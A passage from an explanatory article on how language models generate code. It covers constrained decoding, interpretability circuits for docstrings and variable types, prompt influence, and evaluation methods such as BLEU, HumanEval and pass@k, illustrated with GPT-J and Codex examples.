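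3. The software multiplies each token's probability by its mask value and rescales the results, as in nucleus sampling.
4. It picks a token in the usual way, updates the parser state and repeats. The end-of-text token stays forbidden until the program is complete.

The line about the cake shows the effect. Suppose the model has written `print('Yes, it` and only three tokens could follow, with these invented probabilities:

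| Next token | Result | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `'s` | Closes the string and leaves a stray `s` | 0.80 | 0 |
| ` is` | Continues the string: "Yes, it is" | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| `\` | Begins a correctly marked apostrophe | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Ugare and colleagues tried SynCode on three small models. Without it, 6% of the Python samples and 25% of the Go samples had syntax errors. SynCode removed about 96% of these errors, but the models solved hardly any more problems. LLaMA-7B is a good stand-in for GPT-J, since it is about the same size and did about as well on HumanEval as GPT-J did in Chen and colleagues' tests. Roughly 9% of LLaMA-7B's Python samples had syntax errors, and removing nearly all of them raised its first-attempt success rate from 11.2% to 11.5%.

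### What is left when the syntax is right

*Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) compares the benefit of enforcing grammar with that of enforcing types. The experiments used TypeScript, a form of JavaScript whose compiler checks types before the code runs. Six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters wrote solutions to TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems.

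To find the most that perfect syntax enforcement could achieve, the researchers assumed that every sample with a syntax error would otherwise have compiled. On average across the models, this would have removed 9.0% of the compiler errors on HumanEval and 4.8% on MBPP. They then built a constrained decoder that also keeps track of which names the program has declared and what type each one has. It removed 74.8% and 56.0%. (The paper's main text puts these last two at 75.3% and 52.1%, which fits its per-model counts better.)

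In one example, a program has reached `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` expects a string. CodeLlama 34B continued with `, 10)`, which is syntactically valid but causes a type error. The type-constrained decoder rejects that continuation and searches for operations that turn a number into a string, so it allows `.toString()`.

These are the compiler errors for three of the models on HumanEval, out of 636 samples each:

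| Model | No constraints | Perfect syntax | Types enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 103 | 92 | 44 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 86 | 71 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 17 | 17 | 2 |

The models had evidently learned most of the grammar. They still broke rules about which names exist, what type each has and what a given function expects. These rules are as strict as the grammar, but applying them requires facts that differ from program to program. Even so, few individual tokens were mistakes. With Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, the first token drawn satisfied both grammar and types 99.4% of the time.

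Newer models need even less help with grammar. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Grammar-Based Code Representation*, report that two models about a quarter of GPT-J's size made almost no syntax errors in Python on HumanEval and MBPP, but solved only 35% to 60% of the problems. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) lists common Python errors for four other models, including failed test assertions, missing attributes and mismatched types, all of which arise after parsing. The trend extends to less familiar notation. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), models wrote the annotations that a tool needs to prove a program correct. Parsing and type errors together affected 27% of GPT-4's attempts and 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's.

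Explicit grammar can help even a model that already writes valid syntax. Liang and colleagues gave two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model the same additional Python training, but one copy represented programs as ordinary tokens and the other as the sequence of grammar rules used to build them. The token-based copy solved 43.9% of HumanEval and the grammar-based copy solved 63.4%, though syntax errors weren't a problem for either. The researchers' explanation is that a tiny change in the text can make a correct program wrong, and the grammar-based form makes such changes easier to detect.

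### What constraints can't guarantee

A program can satisfy a grammar constraint and still fail to run or give wrong results. SynCode doesn't check whether a program defines a variable before using it, and a call to `xrange`, which Python 3 removed, would pass any check of grammar alone.

Constrained decoding also doesn't guarantee a finished program. The model can reach its length limit before the program is complete, even if every token left the code completable. All the syntax errors that remained with SynCode came from programs cut off in this way. In *Stay Within Your Bounds*, Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026) estimate in advance how far each parser state is from a complete program, then steer the model towards an ending that fits in the remaining tokens.

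A constraint can also make the output worse. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) notes that rescaling the probabilities one token at a time can distort the model's distribution over whole programs, though commercial and open tools widely use this method because it is simple. The output suffers most when the checker wrongly rejects valid code.

Mündler and colleagues' checker covers only part of TypeScript. To estimate the effect of full coverage, they kept every unconstrained sample that compiled and applied the constraints only to those that didn't. By this estimate, the models solved slightly more problems with constraints, a relative gain of 3.5% when writing code from a description. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, ran the same six models with the constraints on from the start. The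 models almost always solved more problems without them. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of HumanEval without constraints and 72.3% with them.

In one of their examples, the task is to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without constraints, Gemma 2 2B wrote a main function that calls `isPalindrome` and defined that helper underneath, which TypeScript allows. The checker doesn't support calls to functions defined later, so it blocked the name after `is`, and the model completed it as the built-in function `isNaN`. The resulting program satisfied the type rules but gave wrong answers. Of the 4,231 programs that this model wrote without constraints and that compiled, the checker rejected 982.

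Biagiola and colleagues also tried a complete grammar for the configuration-file format TOML. It raised Gemma 2 2B's share of exactly right files from 31% to 48%. Qwen3-Coder-Next, which already made almost no syntax errors, stayed at 62.5%. When they changed one rule to forbid the optional space before an equals sign, Qwen3-Coder-Next's score fell to 1.9%. The space has no meaning in TOML, but forbidding it disrupted the model's output so much that most of its attempts ran out of time.

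## How names, types and docstrings steer the body

Code that parses can still contain errors, and many of these involve facts from earlier in the text, such as the input's name or type. Attention heads have to bring those facts to the position where the model is writing.

A head does this by computing three short lists of numbers at every position, a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. It compares the query at the current position *i* with the key at each position *j* up to *i*, and a softmax turns the results into weights:

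$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j' \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of the lists, 256 in GPT-J. The queries and keys determine where a head gets information from, and the values determine what it copies. The model adds the result to the row of numbers at position *i*, where later layers can use it.

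Heads in different layers can work together. A *previous-token head* attends to the token just before the current one and records it in the current token's row. An *induction head* in a later layer uses these records to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a tokenizer splits Woolf's misspelled `palendrome` into `pal`, `end` and `rome`, and the body later calls the function by name. After the second `pal`, the induction head attends to `end`, whose row records that `pal` came before it, and makes `end` more likely as the next token. The model can then reproduce the typo, even though the correct spelling is much more common in its training text. Researchers first described induction heads in tiny models and then found many of them in large ones.

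### A circuit that completes docstrings

A *circuit* is a small set of a model's components that accounts for much of a behaviour and follows steps people can understand. Researchers traced one in a small model trained on English and Python, with four layers of attention heads and no feedforward blocks. Its task was to predict the next argument name in a docstring, in prompts like this:

```python
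def f(load, size, files, last):
    """Short description

    :param load: first argument
    :param size: second argument
    :param
```

The next word should be `files`. The prompts were filled with random words, so the names' meanings didn't help, but the model still predicted the right name about 75% of the time.

A model could get this right in several ways. It could find the last documented name, `size`, in the signature and take the name after it. It could count the `:param` lines and take the third name in the signature. Or it could rule out the names already used and prefer an early one. The researchers found evidence of the first two. To isolate the first, they added extra names to the signature, as in `f(old, rate, load, size, files, last)`, so that counting would give `load` and elimination would give `old`. The model's success rate fell to 56%, still above the 17% expected from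 guessing among six names.

They then used *activation patching* to find the heads responsible. They ran the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted copy with some of the names changed. Then they repeated the normal run, but replaced the output of a single head at a single position with its output from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for the right name fell, that head had been carrying information that the corruption destroyed. They did this with three kinds of corruption, changing the answer in the signature, the names before it, or the names in the docstring. The results showed this sequence:

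1. In the signature, one previous-token head copies `size` to the comma after it, and another copies it from the comma to `files`. The row for `files` now records that `size` came before it.
2. In the docstring, an induction head at the last `:param` attends to the word that followed the previous `:param`, which is `size`, and copies it. The last position now records which argument came most recently.
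3. Two *argument-mover heads* in the final layer match these records. From the last `:param`, they attend to all the names in the signature, but about twice as strongly to `files`, and copy it to the output.

An induction head alone would have repeated `size`. The circuit instead gets the right answer by using `size` to find a place in the signature. One head did two jobs in the circuit, acting as a previous-token head at a comma and as an induction head at `param`.

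The researchers tested eight heads, including a few that play supporting roles, by replacing the outputs of all the others with corrupted ones. The eight heads alone chose the right name 42% of the time, against 56% for the full model. The researchers estimated that the circuit accounts for at most half of the model's performance, and they left several leads unexplored. Adding three more heads raised the success rate to 58%. Removing two heads from the full model raised its rate to 72%, so some heads evidently work against the right answer.

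The circuit copies names from the signature into the docstring, whereas code completion goes on to write the body. But writing a body also requires finding a name by its relation to other names and copying it. The larger difference is that the model has no feedforward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters.

### Following variables and their types

To use a variable correctly, a model often needs to know its value or type as well as its name. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters to find a variable's value. Each program had 16 assignments, such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`, and ended with a query for one variable. The value could be up to four steps back in a chain of assignments, and other chains served as distractions.

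At first the model guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned a shortcut, picking the number on the first or second line, which was right 56% of the time because the programs tended to start with the numbers that began the longest chains of assignments. Much later in training, it learned to follow the chains, and its accuracy passed 99.9%. Wu and colleagues patched in activations from a copy of each program with a different starting number, and saw attention heads in successive layers copy the number along the chain from one assignment to the next. Even then, when the answer was on the first line of a program with two or more steps, an early layer still sent it straight to the end.

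Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, traced how a model keeps track of a variable's type. They trained small models on Python while forcing most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. In one task, the prompt sets a variable `current` to an empty set, `set()`, or an empty string, `""`. When the name appears again, the model must choose between `.add`, which works on a set, and `+=`, which extends a string.

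Two attention heads are mainly responsible for this. The first copies the name `current` to the token `set()` or `""`. At the later `current`, the second attends to the token that carries the same name and copies its type. The docstring circuit uses the same method, with one head leaving a label that another head uses to find the right place.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so the researchers also tried to connect the two kinds. They trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary four-layer one, with a learned translation between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote.

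Evidence from models of GPT-J's size and above is less complete. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) examined circuits for entity binding, which means keeping track of which item belongs with which label, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found for one position in the text worked less well the further the tested position was from it. A circuit traced on one kind of prompt may therefore explain little about a slightly different one.

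Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, trained a network to recognise patterns in attention weights as if they were images, rather than tracing individual steps. They used StarCoder2, a family of code models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, on real Java files. They could predict from the patterns alone whether a completion would be correct, with 55% to 70% accuracy depending on the task. Switching off selected heads improved the model's next-token accuracy by up to 13.6%, but switching off too many made accuracy collapse.

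Other researchers use *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact out of a model's activations. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, probed five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters for the job each variable does, such as adding up a total, stepping through a list or keeping the best value so far. They compared code with copies edited so that the variable no longer did that job. In one of the layers they tested, probes that read the activations at the variable's own name ranked the original above the edited copy only 50% to 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Probes that read the activations at the end of the statement did so 79% to 92% of the time. Information about a variable's job becomes available only after the model has read what the code does with the variable. Replacing the name with a neutral one made little difference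 to the probes' scores.

A probe may read a fact that the model doesn't use. Vasson and colleagues tested for use by adding the activation pattern for a role while a model wrote code. In one chosen example, this turned a function that returned 0 into a working search for the most common item. In another, it changed a correct check for whether one string contains another into a check for whether they are equal. Overall, adding these patterns did not clearly produce more changes that left the code passing its tests than adding random patterns did. An October 2025 paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, described the mechanistic understanding of code generation as limited. The studies since then haven't traced a whole function from its docstring to its body.

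### Which words of the description matter

Measuring which words in a description affect the code is easier than tracing how they do it. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers When Generating Code?*, compared six models, including GPT-J-6B and GPT-4, with human programmers. Two experienced programmers marked the words they considered essential in 1,138 task descriptions, and a third checked a sample. On average, they marked 7 of the 29.6 words in a description. Nearly half of the marked words and phrases were properties, such as "first" or "all", and only 2.6% were data types.

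The researchers tried twelve ways of measuring a model's attention. The one that agreed best with the programmers overall replaces each word of the description in turn with a guess from another language model, BERT, has the model write the code again and measures how much the code changes. It doesn't use attention heads. To compare the most influential words with the programmers' choices, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. With this method, alpha stayed below 0.3 for every model. GPT-J scored 0.26 on its five most influential tokens.

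This agreement is weak, but about half of GPT-J's top five tokens came from words that the programmers had marked, roughly twice the share expected by chance. The results also depended on the method. One way of adding up attention weights gave an alpha of 0.48 for CodeParrot, a small code model, while another gave GPT-J −0.21. Attention weights can mislead because where one head attends may depend on another head's output. An induction head, for example, attends to the token after a match, but its weights don't show the previous-token head that made the match possible.

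Closer agreement with programmers was not associated with better code either. CodeParrot solved 3.6% of the problems but had one of the highest agreement scores under the word-replacement method. GPT-4 solved 67% and had the lowest score under that method, although another method put it level with the other models. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may process descriptions differently from people.

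They also examined 211 wrong solutions, 172 from a code model called CodeGen-2.7B and 39 from GPT-4. They could explain 57 of them, or 27%, by one of five patterns:

| Pattern | Errors | What the description requested | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored a condition | 6 | Match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s | A check that requires at least one "b" |
| Ignored a describing word | 13 | Raise each element of a list to a power | Raises one element to the power |
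| Ignored the operation | 6 | Count matching pairs in two lists | Checks whether the lists are equal |
| Ignored a data type | 7 | Find words with a "z" in the middle | Compares two slices of the word, with no "z" |
| Linked a word to the wrong code | 25 | Compute the *n*th Bell number | Computes a factorial |

The last and most common pattern isn't a failure of attention. "Bell" was among the most influential words, but the model connected it to the wrong formula. Without that pattern, missing attention explains 32 of the 211 errors, or 15%. The study examined only wrong solutions, so it can't show whether working solutions neglect important words just as often. The explanations covered 31% of the errors from CodeGen, the weaker model, and 8% of GPT-4's. None of the errors came from GPT-J.

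### When the prompt loses influence

As a model writes, its own code makes up more and more of the text it reads. In *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, Tian and Zhang (2025) measured the share of the last layer's attention that went to the prompt in five code models. The share fell as the code grew longer, an effect they call attention dilution. They suspect it causes many errors, because a model that relies mostly on its recent output can build on an early mistake or miss a requirement.

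Part of the fall happens because a head's weights always add up to 1. If a head attended equally to every token, a 100-token prompt would get half of its attention after 100 tokens of code and a fifth after 400. A smaller share is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost track of the task. Tian and Zhang also found that failed solutions were longer than successful ones at the same difficulty level, by about 40% on easy and medium problems and 96% on hard ones. The extra length could cause these failures, but a model that doesn't know how to solve a problem may also write more code.

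Their stronger evidence comes from an intervention. At each step, the model computes its scores twice, once with the full prompt and once with the important words masked. The difference shows how much those words affect the next token, and the method magnifies it:

$$z = z_{\text{masked}} + \omega\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{masked}})$$

Setting ω to 1 leaves the model's scores unchanged, and a larger ω strengthens the effect of the chosen words. In one example, CodeLlama-7B ignored the word "upper" in a request about uppercase vowels, and the method corrected the error. The largest gain was for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on HumanEval, where the success rate rose from 75.6% to 88.5%, higher than that of the 33-billion-parameter version.

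This shows that models often underuse information in the prompt, but not that long output is the reason, since the method strengthens the chosen words from the first token onwards. When tests were available, the researchers applied the method only after a first solution had failed one, so the model got a second, different attempt at the problems it had missed.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues found that one of their sparse models determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. In a long list, the average becomes too small, and the model closes a nested list with a single bracket. They predicted this failure from the mechanism, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

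### The code that comes with a phrase

A description can also have too much influence. GPT-J's usually correct answers to `is_even(i)` got much worse when Woolf added "in factorial O(n!) time" to the docstring, a request for a method whose running time grows with the factorial of the input. (The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) One of the six published completions begins like this:

```python
    for e in range(2, i):
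        if i % e == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

This is the prime-number test, so it returns `False` for 4 and `True` for 7. Another completion computes a factorial:

```python
    a = 1
    while i != 0:
        a *= i
        i -= 1
    return i % 2 == 0
```

The loop multiplies `a` by every number from `i` down to 1, then tests `i`, which is always 0 by then, so the function returns `True` for every positive integer. Testing `a` wouldn't have helped, because the factorial of any number from 2 upwards is even. The loop also takes only `i` steps, far fewer than the factorial.

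A third completion, `return i == (i + 1) % 2`, returns `False` for every integer. Another ignored the new phrase and gave the usual correct test. The most likely explanation is that the phrase made the model more likely to produce code from discussions of slow algorithms, including prime tests and factorials, without making it any better at combining the two requirements. A few outputs from one prompt can illustrate this effect, but they are too few to measure it.

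Names have similar associations, and they matter more when the signature gives no types. The signature `is_bird(img)` doesn't specify what `img` is. Different GPT-J completions treat it as an array of pixels, an object with a `file` attribute, or a string to convert to lower case. Each of these would fit some real program, but at most one could fit the user's. An annotation such as `img: str` would have ruled out most of them.

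Common habits can override a name in the prompt. One of Woolf's signatures is `should_terminate(Person)`, with a capital letter that Python programmers normally reserve for classes. Most of the published bodies copy `Person` correctly, but one refers to `person.life_expectancy` and crashes, because `person` doesn't exist. Names can also mislead a model that describes code instead of writing it. OpenAI's researchers trained a version of Codex to write docstrings from finished code, and one of its most common mistakes was to rely too heavily on the function's name and describe a problem unrelated to the body.

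### Chained steps and mixed-up variables

Language models have more trouble with a docstring that describes several operations than with each operation alone. OpenAI's researchers tested this in 2021 with 13 simple string operations, such as "convert the string to lowercase", "remove every third character from the string" and "reverse the order of words". Each has a one-line solution in Python. They joined random operations into longer docstrings, so writing the corresponding lines in order gives a correct answer.

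The pass rate of the 12-billion-parameter Codex fell by a factor of two to three with each added operation. At that rate, a five-step chain would succeed 16 to 81 times less often than a single step. The researchers noted that a human programmer who can implement a chain of two operations can implement a longer one.

Later models did much better on short functions but still struggled with long, detailed specifications. BigCodeBench has 1,140 practical Python tasks with complex instructions, drawing on 139 libraries. In Tian and Zhang's tests, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, released in 2023, solved 75.6% of HumanEval but only 12.7% of BigCodeBench. BigCodeBench also requires knowledge of the libraries, so the gap isn't due to the complex instructions alone, and models have improved a lot since then.

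Codex also applied operations to the wrong variables. In one example, the docstring tells the model to add 3 to `y`, subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, and return the product of the four numbers. Codex wrote:

```python
def do_work(x, y, z, w):
    t = y + 3
    u = x - 4
    v = z * w
    return v
```

The first two lines are right, but the function never uses their results. It also doesn't subtract anything from `w`, and it returns the product of two numbers instead of four. With inputs of 5, 1, 2 and 6, it returns 12 instead of 16. The researchers compared the mistake to those of image generators, which can attach a described colour or shape to the wrong object.

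A HumanEval problem shows the same confusion in a shorter description. The function `x_or_y(n, x, y)` should return `x` if `n` is a prime number and `y` otherwise. OpenAI's researchers published eight random Codex solutions, and all of them are wrong. Three check whether `n` is divisible by `x`, which has nothing to do with whether `n` is prime. The docstring gives the example `x_or_y(7, 34, 12)`, which should return 34, but these three return 12. Yet when the whole task was to write `is_prime(n)`, three of the eight published solutions were correct.

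## Testing whether a generated function is correct

Codex's prime-number functions were judged by running them on inputs with known answers. In 2021 that was still a fairly new way to evaluate code models. Many researchers instead compared the generated code with a human-written *reference solution*, a method borrowed from machine translation.

### Why resemblance to a correct solution isn't enough

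BLEU, the score that Miceli Barone and Sennrich used for their translation system, compares sequences of one to four tokens. If *p*ₙ is the share of the output's *n*-token sequences that also occur in the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The factor *B* is 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is $e^{1-r/c}$, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the output. This prevents a short fragment from getting a high score.

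Suppose the reference is `return s == s[::-1]`, and count each name, number and symbol as one token. The table scores a broken version without the minus sign and a working function that GPT-J wrote:

| Function | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BLEU (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return s == s[::1]` (wrong) | 9/9 | 7/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 72 |
| `return "".join(s[::-1]) == s` (right) | 10/15 | 7/14 | 5/13 | 4/12 | 45 |

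The working function loses many more points for a redundant call to `join`, which doesn't change the result, than the broken one loses for a missing character that makes it useless.

Chen and colleagues also found that BLEU was an unreliable measure of whether Codex's programs were correct. They scored every program that the 12-billion-parameter model had written for their benchmark at a temperature of 0.8, using their own solutions as references. In their published plots, which cover four randomly chosen problems, the scores of right and wrong programs overlap so much that no cut-off could separate them, and wrong programs often score higher than right ones. A model could therefore improve its BLEU score without getting any more programs right.

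*A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes several other similarity measures, which have related weaknesses. Exact match accepts only code identical to the reference, so it rejects both functions in the table. Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and the broken function is one change away from the reference. CodeBLEU adds to BLEU a comparison of the two programs' grammatical structure and of the paths that values take through them, and its scores match programmers' ratings better than BLEU's do. But deleting the minus sign changes only a small part of the structure, and `s` still takes the same path to the `return` line.

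Researchers still use similarity to reference code where they can't easily measure the result they care about. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of code quality, gives the example of NoFunEval, a benchmark that includes edits to make code faster. Speed is hard to measure consistently across devices, so NoFunEval compares the model's edit with a reference edit, and an equally good edit of a different kind gets a low score.

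### HumanEval

A *unit test* calls a function with a chosen input and compares the result with the expected answer, so it accepts any function that returns that answer, however it is written. Programmers already judge their own code this way, which Chen and colleagues considered perhaps the most convincing reason to judge models' code the same way.

Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. The problems involve understanding a description, simple algorithms and basic mathematics, and some resemble easy job-interview questions. The researchers wrote them all by hand because Codex had trained on a large share of GitHub, which already contained solutions to many existing problems. More than ten public repositories held solutions from the contest site Codeforces alone. (Solutions to HumanEval have since turned up in training text too.)

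OpenAI publishes each problem as a record with a prompt, a reference solution, the tests and the name of the function to call. An evaluation works like this:

1. The model reads the prompt, which often includes a few examples of inputs and outputs, and writes a body until it produces a stop sequence.
2. A test program joins the prompt, the body and the tests into one file.
3. It runs the file in a *sandbox*, an environment that isolates the code from the network and the rest of the computer. This precaution matters because GitHub contains malicious programs, and nobody has checked what the generated code does.
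4. The completion counts as correct only if it passes every test.

Running the tests takes little time. In the example in *human eval*, OpenAI's published test program, it takes about 16 minutes to check 200 completions for each problem, or 32,800 programs.

The problems vary greatly in difficulty. Chen and colleagues give three examples, with the chance that a single completion by the largest Codex model passes the tests:

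- Adding 1 to every element of a list: 90%.
- Adding up the odd numbers at even positions in a list: 17%.
- Undoing a given function that scrambles a string by rotating each group of three characters: 0.5%.

### Eight palindrome functions, tested by hand

The eight palindrome functions that Woolf published are short enough to trace by hand, and five strings are enough to tell them apart. The empty string, "a" and "aba" are palindromes, while "ab" and "abca" are not. The results are for Python 3, with wrong ones in bold.

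| | Method | `""` | `"a"` | `"aba"` | `"ab"` | `"abca"` | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *Expected result* | True | True | True | False | False | |
| 1 | Reverses the string, passes it through `join`, compares | True | True | True | False | False | Right |
| 2 | Compares `s[0:length]` with `s[length::-1]` | True | True | True | False | False | Right |
| 3 | Compares the string with a list of its characters | **False** | **False** | **False** | False | False | Always False |
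| 4 | Splits the string into words, compares the reversed list with itself | True | True | True | **True** | **True** | Always True |
| 5 | Rebuilds the string backwards using `xrange` | **crash** | **crash** | **crash** | **crash** | **crash** | Right in Python 2 only |
| 6 | Compares the first and last characters | **False** | True | True | False | **True** | Wrong |
| 7 | Rejects odd lengths, then compares pairs of characters | True | **False** | **False** | **True** | **crash** | Wrong |
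| 8 | Adds the reversed string to the end of the original, compares | True | **False** | **False** | False | False | False for all but `""` |

Two of the eight functions are correct in Python 3, and a third is correct in Python 2. In Function 2, the start index of the slice `s[length::-1]` is one place past the end of the string. Python starts at the last character instead of raising an error, so the slice is the whole string reversed.

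Function 3 stores a reversed list of the string's characters as `a`, but then returns `s == list(s)`, which is always `False` because a Python string never equals a list. Returning `a == list(s)` would have been correct. Function 8 contains the check `if str[i] == str[i]`, which always succeeds because it compares a character with itself. The helper function therefore returns the string followed by its reverse ("abaaba" for "aba"), which equals the original only when the string is empty.

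Whether testing catches a wrong function depends on the tests chosen. A tester who tried only "aba" and "ab" would accept function 6, which fails on "abca". Function 4 ignores the string and still gives three right answers out of five. HumanEval requires a completion to pass every test because partial credit would reward a function that always returns `True`.

The empty string is harder to judge. Most programmers would count it as a palindrome, and the standard one-line solution returns `True` for it, but Woolf's docstring doesn't mention it. Function 6 deliberately returns `False` for it. Even without that test, Function 6 would still be wrong because it gives the wrong answer for "abca".

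These results don't give GPT-J's error rate on the prompt, because Woolf chose the eight functions by hand. The selection omits the one-line solution, which was a common output, so it probably makes GPT-J look worse at palindromes than it was. Measuring an error rate requires testing every completion or a random sample.

### Scoring more than one attempt

The score pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* completions passes all the tests, averaged over the problems. The direct way to measure it is to generate *k* completions for each problem and count the problems with at least one success, but that score varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues generated more completions than they needed and used this formula:

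$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\mathbb{E}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

- *n* is the number of completions generated for each problem, 200 in their tests.
- *c* is the number of those that passed all the tests.
- *k* is the number of attempts the score allows, up to 100 in their tests.
- $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* completions from the *n*.
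- $\binom{n-c}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose *k* completions that all failed. It is zero if there are fewer than *k* failures.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the problems.

The fraction is the chance that *k* completions drawn at random from the *n* all failed. Suppose a model writes five completions for a problem and two pass. Three of the ten possible pairs contain only failures, so the problem contributes 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 to pass@2.

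The formula from Chen and colleagues gives the right score on average. If each completion passes with probability *p*, all the completions in any given set of *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the fraction in the formula is an average over all possible sets. Using the success rate, 2/5, to compute 1 − (1 − 2/5)² = 0.64 gives too low a score on average, because it treats the two attempts as if they could be the same completion drawn twice. Chen and colleagues found that some of this underestimate remained even when *n* was more than five times *k*.

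Generating extra completions helps much more when tests are available to choose among them. Codex-S, a version of Codex further trained on correct standalone functions, solved 37.7% of HumanEval problems with one completion per problem. With 100 completions per problem, it solved 77.5% when researchers used the tests to choose one, and 44.5% when they instead chose the completion with the highest average log-probability per token.

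### GPT-J's scores

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-J on HumanEval alongside GPT-Neo and many sizes of Codex:

| Model | Parameters | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.41% | 11.27% | 21.37% |
| GPT-J-6B | 6 billion | 11.62% | 15.74% | 27.74% |
| Codex-300M | 300 million | 13.17% | 20.37% | 36.27% |
| Codex-12B | 12 billion | 28.81% | 46.81% | 72.31% |

The paper's abstract gives 11.4% for GPT-J's first attempt instead of 11.62%, a difference of about a third of one problem, which is too small to affect any comparison. Codex-300M's lead over GPT-J was small at one attempt but grew to more than eight points at 100. At 100 attempts, GPT-J looks closer to Codex's 85-million-parameter version, which reached 22.4%.

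GPT-J gained surprisingly little from extra attempts. If it had an 11.62% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, ten attempts would solve

$$1 - (1 - 0.1162)^{10} \approx 0.71$$

or about 71% of the problems, and 100 attempts would solve practically all of them. It actually solved 15.74% with ten attempts, and 72% of the problems remained unsolved after 100. Its successes must have been concentrated in a few problems that it usually got right, while on most of the others it had little or no chance. A simple model that fits the first two scores gives GPT-J about a 74% chance on 26 of the 164 problems and no chance on the rest. To reach 27.74% with 100 attempts, it must also have had a small chance on about 20 more.

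An average hides the differences between the three Codex examples. Codex's chances of solving them are 90%, 17% and 0.5%, which average about 36%. If it had a 36% chance on every problem, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. With the real chances, at least one of ten attempts almost always succeeds on the first problem, but only 84% of the time on the second and 5% on the third, which averages 63%.

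The scores in the table may come from different temperatures. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-J at 0.2 and 0.8 and GPT-Neo at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, then reported the best result for each number of attempts. This doesn't weaken the conclusion. GPT-J's best score with ten attempts was 15.74%, so whichever temperature gave it 11.62% on one attempt can't have scored higher than 15.74% on ten.

A newer 16-billion-parameter Italian model showed the opposite pattern, solving 45.2% of HumanEval problems on one attempt and 92.0% within eight (*Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs*, 2026). If its chance were the same on every problem, it would solve 99% within eight attempts. The actual result is close to that, so the model had a reasonable chance on nearly every problem. Its prompts, unlike GPT-J's, asked it to reason in words before writing code.

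### How a wrong function passes

Tests check only the inputs they contain, so leaving out one input can let wrong code pass. Five of Codex's eight published solutions to `is_prime(n)` failed. One had no code beyond a placeholder. The other four were right for every whole number from 2 upwards but failed because they returned `True` for 1, even though the docstring gives 1 as an example of a number that isn't prime. If the tests had left out 1, seven of the eight solutions would have passed.

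The tests were also too lenient with one of the three that did pass:

```python
    prime = True
    if n == 1:
        return False
    for i in range(2, n):
        if n % i == 0:
            prime = False
    return prime
```

For 0 or any negative number, `range(2, n)` is empty, so the function returns `True`. If the tests had included a negative number, only two of the eight would have passed.

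Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, measured how often such errors escape. Their framework, EvalPlus, creates additional tests automatically:

1. ChatGPT reads a problem's reference solution and some existing inputs, then proposes about 30 new inputs meant to expose mistakes.
2. A program changes these inputs repeatedly according to their type. It might add 1 to a number, remove an item from a list or repeat part of a string. In an hour per problem it generates about 1,000 more inputs.
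3. Hand-written conditions, such as `n > 0`, remove inputs that the function isn't supposed to handle. The researchers added conditions to 83 of the 164 problems.
4. The generated function and the reference solution run on every input, and any difference in their results counts as a failure.

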